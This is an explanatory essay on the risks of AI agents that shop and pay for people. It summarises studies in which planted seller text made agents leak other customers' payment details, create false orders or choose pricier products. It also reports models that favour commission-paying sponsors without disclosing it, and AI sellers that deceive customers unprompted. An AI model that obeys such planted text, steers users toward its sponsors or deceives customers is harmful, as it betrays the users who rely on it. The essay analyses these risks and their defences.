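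*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for fictional customers and other agents sold for fictional restaurants and contractors. A customer's agent might have to find the cheapest restaurant that had both a certain dish and outdoor seating. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, fake reviews or planted instructions.

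Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to the manipulation tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though Gemini had some trouble with the most forceful planted instructions. GPT-4o and two small downloadable models often sent every payment to the manipulative business when they encountered planted instructions.

The agents also chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Even if no hotel tried to exploit this, Mira's agent could pick a worse room because the hotel offering it replied first.

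In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested Google's AP2 payment protocol with Google's own sample software, changing only the text a shop writes about its products. On the Gemini Flash-Lite models they tested first, this text got the agent to look up another customer's payment details in 90% of trials, create a false order in 56%, and choose a more expensive product in 73.3%. These rates are for the most effective wording the researchers found, so they are closer to a worst case than an average.

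The steered choice is the hardest to prevent. The planted text made a claim about something such as stock and gave no command, so training a model to ignore planted commands does not protect against it. The text steered all 17 Google models in the test, with success rates between 23% and 73%. The rate was 41% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when it read the same text on a web page.

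The signatures stayed valid throughout. Limits in the mandate would have stopped some of the manipulations, as would a check that the order matches what the shop displayed:

| What the text achieves | List of permitted payees | Price ceiling | Comparing the order with the shop's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to a different account | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |
| The price goes up | Doesn't stop it | Stops it, if the ceiling is the displayed price | Stops it |
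| An extra item appears, with the same total | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |
| The agent picks a more expensive product | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if the ceiling is below that product's price | Doesn't stop it |

Nothing is wrong with the order in the last row, because the shop does sell that product at that price. If a hotel's text led Mira's agent to book a €370 room instead of a €250 one, her €500 limit would not stop the booking.

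Attacks of this kind also work outside shopping. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested five models on 90 cases in which an attacker tampered with something the agent needed for its decision, such as its rules or its information about the current situation. Without a defence, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded. Restricting which tools the agent could use reduced this only to 15.4%, because the agent was using the right tools but relying on false information.

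Sellers may be able to sway AI agents even without lying. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) added a true but meaningless safety statement to a product listing. Some leading models then penalized competing products that lacked the statement, although the listing broke none of the platform's rules.

Real shoppers have also been exposed to deception. The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley lost its website after going into administration in January 2026, and fraudsters set up copies of it. RUSI cites a scam-checking service that found ChatGPT recommending some of these copies in June. A customer who asked only for a recommendation could look at the site before paying, but an agent with permission to buy might have gone ahead and paid.

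A seller's software can also do things the seller doesn't want. *Toolflation* (2026) reviews studies of AI sellers and notes that some models deceived customers when they had an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so, while others almost never did. Mira's agent could verify that it was dealing with the hotel's real agent and still receive a promise that nobody at the hotel had intended.

There are two good replies to all this. First, people get fooled too. Fraudsters trick company bookkeepers into paying false invoices, and nobody concludes that banks should stop identifying companies. Second, models are improving. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks hidden in what the agent read succeeded 23.4% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 2.9–5.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. None of these studies covers the strongest models on sale in December 2026, which may do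 better.

But a buyer can't assume that a newer or more expensive model is safer. Louck and colleagues found Google's larger Pro models about as easy to steer as most of its cheap ones. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models on general tasks, reports that attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average and 41.9% of the time against the most vulnerable model, a Gemini model released that year. Resisting attacks can also lead a model to complete fewer tasks. Only 8.4% of the attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75% to 53% when it was under attack.

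Even a very low success rate matters when one deceptive page can reach many agents. If 100,000 agents read a hotel's deceptive page and 1.2% of them are fooled, the hotel gets 1,200 bookings it shouldn't have. A con artist who phones bookkeepers has to fool them one at a time.

Identifying Mira's agent is still worthwhile because it shows whom to contact and whose limits apply. A valid signature is good evidence that her agent made the booking, but much weaker evidence that she wanted it.

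### Punishing something with nothing to lose

A bank clerk tempted to help a money launderer may refuse because he could lose his job or go to prison. An AI agent has no job, savings or freedom to lose, so investigators could not punish it in these ways even if they traced a fraud to the exact copy of the software responsible.

A company can't go to prison either, but the law still punishes companies. A fine takes money from the owners, and courts can jail managers or ban them from the industry. Gong points out that when software does the work, the legal principal is still a person or an institution. So the threat of punishment only has to deter Mira or her provider.

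This reply is mostly right, but companies differ from agents in one important way. An employee who is about to break the law for a company may refuse or report his boss because he fears punishment. A provider can train an agent to refuse harmful requests, but the threat of punishment can't deter the agent when it acts. The threat has to influence people earlier, when the provider decides how much testing to pay for or when Mira sets her limits. It does little to prevent failures that neither of them could have foreseen.

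A simple condition shows when the threat is strong enough. Suppose a precaution would prevent a certain harm. A provider that cares only about money will take the precaution if

c < p × min(F, A)

Here c is the cost of the precaution, p is the chance that investigators trace the harm to the provider, F is the penalty, and A is the most the provider can pay.

Suppose a precautionary test costs €1 million and the penalty is €10 million. If investigators trace 5% of cases to the provider, its expected penalty if it skips the test is €500,000, so skipping is cheaper. If better records raise that rate to 50%, the expected penalty is €5 million, and the test is worth paying for. Tracing can therefore deter a provider even though it can't deter the agent.

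Fines fail to deter people who can't pay them. If someone with €2,000 runs a downloaded model at home and has a 50% chance of being fined, their expected loss is at most €1,000, however large the fine. Prison might deter a person who means to commit fraud, but a criminal conviction usually requires more than carelessness. Finance has the same problem with shell companies, which may own nothing and have owners nobody can find.

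Reputation could partly replace punishment. A shop can refuse an agent with bad ratings whether or not the agent cares, and the agent's owner then loses business. So far the ratings are poor evidence. According to ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, an online tracker with no named author, 38% of the 817,827 agent ratings it has read came from ten blockchain addresses, and 89% of rated agents had only one rater. An owner could also drop an agent with bad ratings and register a new one.

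Deterrence is therefore strongest against large providers, which have money to lose and can change how their agents behave. That is a reason to make sure every trace leads to somebody who can pay.

### Payments without a gatekeeper

Gong observes that in ordinary finance, software can't become a customer on its own. Somebody first has to open an account and pass the bank's checks. On a public blockchain, a program can control its own address without an account. It needs only a wallet, which at its simplest is a secret key that the program can generate itself. If the program also runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer, no provider can shut it down.

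The x402 system lets such a program pay for things on the web. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains how a payment works:

1. The agent asks a web service for something, such as a set of data.
2. The service replies with the code 402, which means "Payment Required", along with a price, an address and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs a stablecoin payment, and the blockchain records it.
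4. The service sends the data.

The code has been part of the web's technical rules since 1997, but nobody had a cheap way to make such small payments. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase revived it in May 2025. A payment on Coinbase's Base blockchain costs less than a cent to process and requires no account or human approval.

By September 2026 agents had made more than 138 million of these payments on Base, 87% of them for ten cents or less. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* describes a study that counted 136.7 million payments on Base worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. Muse's users, who spend an average of $200 per purchase, would spend as much in about 220,000 purchases.

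It is also unclear how much of this is real trade. The researchers said the totals are little evidence that anyone delivered a service. ASPERN tracks agent payments on x402 and other systems, and 446 addresses make 87% of the payments it tracks. It can identify the agent behind only 584 of 39,843 payers, or 1.5%. The concentration could come from a few busy companies, or from people paying themselves to make a service look popular.

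One might reply that finance has never had a gatekeeper at every entrance, because people can pay each other in cash. But cash is bulky and somebody has to carry it, while a program can send stablecoins to another continent in seconds. Several control points do remain:

- **Exchanges.** Many people buy and sell stablecoins through exchanges, which in most large economies must check their customers.
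- **Issuers.** Some companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them at a particular address.
- **Cloud companies.** Amazon's cloud business has added budget and time limits to its payment service for agents. Someone who runs an agent at home can avoid them.
- **Shops.** Muse can buy from every shop that uses Shopify but not from Amazon, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon*, reports.
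- **The physical world.** An airline needs to know who will be on the plane, whoever or whatever bought the ticket.

These controls, copied from banking, would cover Mira's trip well. They would be weakest for an agent that earned stablecoins by selling digital services and spent them on computing power, because it would never need a bank, an exchange or a delivery address. FintecDaily reports that access to AI models is already the largest category of x402 purchases. The amounts are small for now.

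### Harm that no refund can reverse

Mira's €800 budget limits how much money she can lose, but she has no similar limit for information. If her agent tells a hotel that she is coming to Lisbon for medical treatment, she loses no money at the time, but she can't take the information back.

Information is also hard to control with a simple permission. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to share it. If Mira's agent sends her medical letter to an outside translation service, it discloses the contents, even though translating the letter was part of its job.

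Checks on mandates may come too late to protect information. In Louck and colleagues' experiments, the agent looked up another customer's payment details before it had put together an order, so there was no mandate yet to check the lookup against. A leak can also cost money later. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) studies shopping agents that receive a written description of the customer but no numerical limits. If Mira's agent passed such a description to a seller, for example by introducing her as a busy executive, the seller might charge her more.

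The agent can cause similar problems through contracts and messages. Suppose it signs Mira up for a travel club whose terms let the club share her data. Because membership is free, the sign-up passes every spending limit and her bank has no record of it. The bank would also have no record if the agent wrote to her employer that she will be away for two weeks, when she had asked for only two days.

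Courts can award damages for a breach of confidence, and banks have long had duties to protect their customers' secrets. But Mira first has to discover the harm. A stolen €370 appears on her bank statement, while a leaked diagnosis may show up only as a slightly high insurance quote, with nothing to connect it to her agent.

Prevention therefore matters more for private information than for payments. Zhou and Zhang survey systems that attach restrictions to information and enforce them wherever it goes. Mira's passport number could carry a label that allows it to be sent to the airline but not to a price-comparison site. This works only if the labels are accurate and every program that handles the information enforces them. A simpler protection is to give the agent less information, since it can't leak the medical letter if it never sees it.

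### Agents with divided loyalties

Mira's agent can serve her badly without being deceived if its provider earns more from one airline than another. Suppose two similar flights cost €230 and €430, and the provider receives a commission on the second. The agent can book the €430 flight without exceeding her €500 limit, and every credential and signature will be valid.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this case. They had 23 models recommend flights on behalf of a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, and 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude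 4.5 Opus 28%.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. These results come from a laboratory test of what models do when a company nudges them with instructions, so they don't show that any provider does this.

Customers may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models, and found that a short instruction from the user removed the effect in all of them. The exception was harmful products, where the instruction didn't apply. But customers have to know they need the instruction, and they are less likely to think of it when an agent shops for them in the background.

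Steering works on people as well. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this with a controlled shopping task. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), two experiments with 2,012 people found that a persuasive AI got many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. The experiments found no significant sign that people valued those books less afterwards, so the steering may have changed their choices without leaving them much worse off.

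There is less evidence from real products. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, describes an instruction file that Profound says it extracted from Muse in September. Its instructions require Muse to fill its top five results with well-known sellers and to check at most three shops on the open web. Customers can buy a product inside the chat only if it is in Meta's own catalogue. Profound, which sells software for tracking how agents treat brands, warns that the file may have changed.

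These rules favour established brands, but they aren't proof that Meta steers customers for its own gain. The file's first instruction is to save the shopper money. In Profound's small test of 50 requests, Meta's catalogue supplied about 95% of the products Muse considered, but typically only two of the six products it showed.

The clearest evidence of a product favouring its maker comes from programming. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested two coding agents by asking them to write programs that needed to use an AI model. Anthropic's Claude Code chose Anthropic's service more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. Outside Claude Code, the same Claude model chose Anthropic's service only 22% of the time.

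So most of Claude's preference came from the software around the model. That software includes a description of how to work with Anthropic's service, which seems to have made the model more likely to choose that service. Anthropic may not have intended this, but the developer pays Anthropic for the service either way.

Stockbrokers have a similar conflict of interest, but the law limits how they can act on it. An American broker must make a reasonable effort to get clients the best available price. When recommending an investment to an ordinary customer, the broker must also act in the customer's best interest and disclose conflicts. Brokers may still accept payment for sending orders to a particular trading firm, as long as they disclose it, so the rules allow some divided loyalty even in finance.

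The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* calls for a stricter duty, requiring agents to act in good faith for their users. It predicts that AI companies will object that their models are too complex to guarantee loyalty, and replies that this would be a reason not to release them. That reply goes too far, because even a provider that does not fully understand its model knows which commissions it accepts and what instructions it gives the model, and a duty of loyalty could start with those.

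The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* would also accept a weaker rule, under which an agent may serve a company if its users understand that it does. The provider's ordinary software would have to tell users this, because models don't do so reliably. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 Opus favoured sponsors less often than most models, but it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time.

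Labels can also have odd effects on agents. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites a finding by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) that shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. A shopping site could therefore steer other companies' agents by endorsing products instead of selling labelled advertisements.

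A broker's duty to find the best price would be hard to enforce on an agent's individual purchases. A share is the same wherever the broker buys it, so a regulator can compare the price with others available at that moment. Hotel rooms differ, and a €370 room near the centre may be better value than a €300 room by the airport. Regulators could instead repeat the same request many times with and without a commission, much as Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials of each combination they tested. If the agent recommended the €370 room much more often when the agent's provider earned a commission on it, the room's location wouldn't explain the difference.
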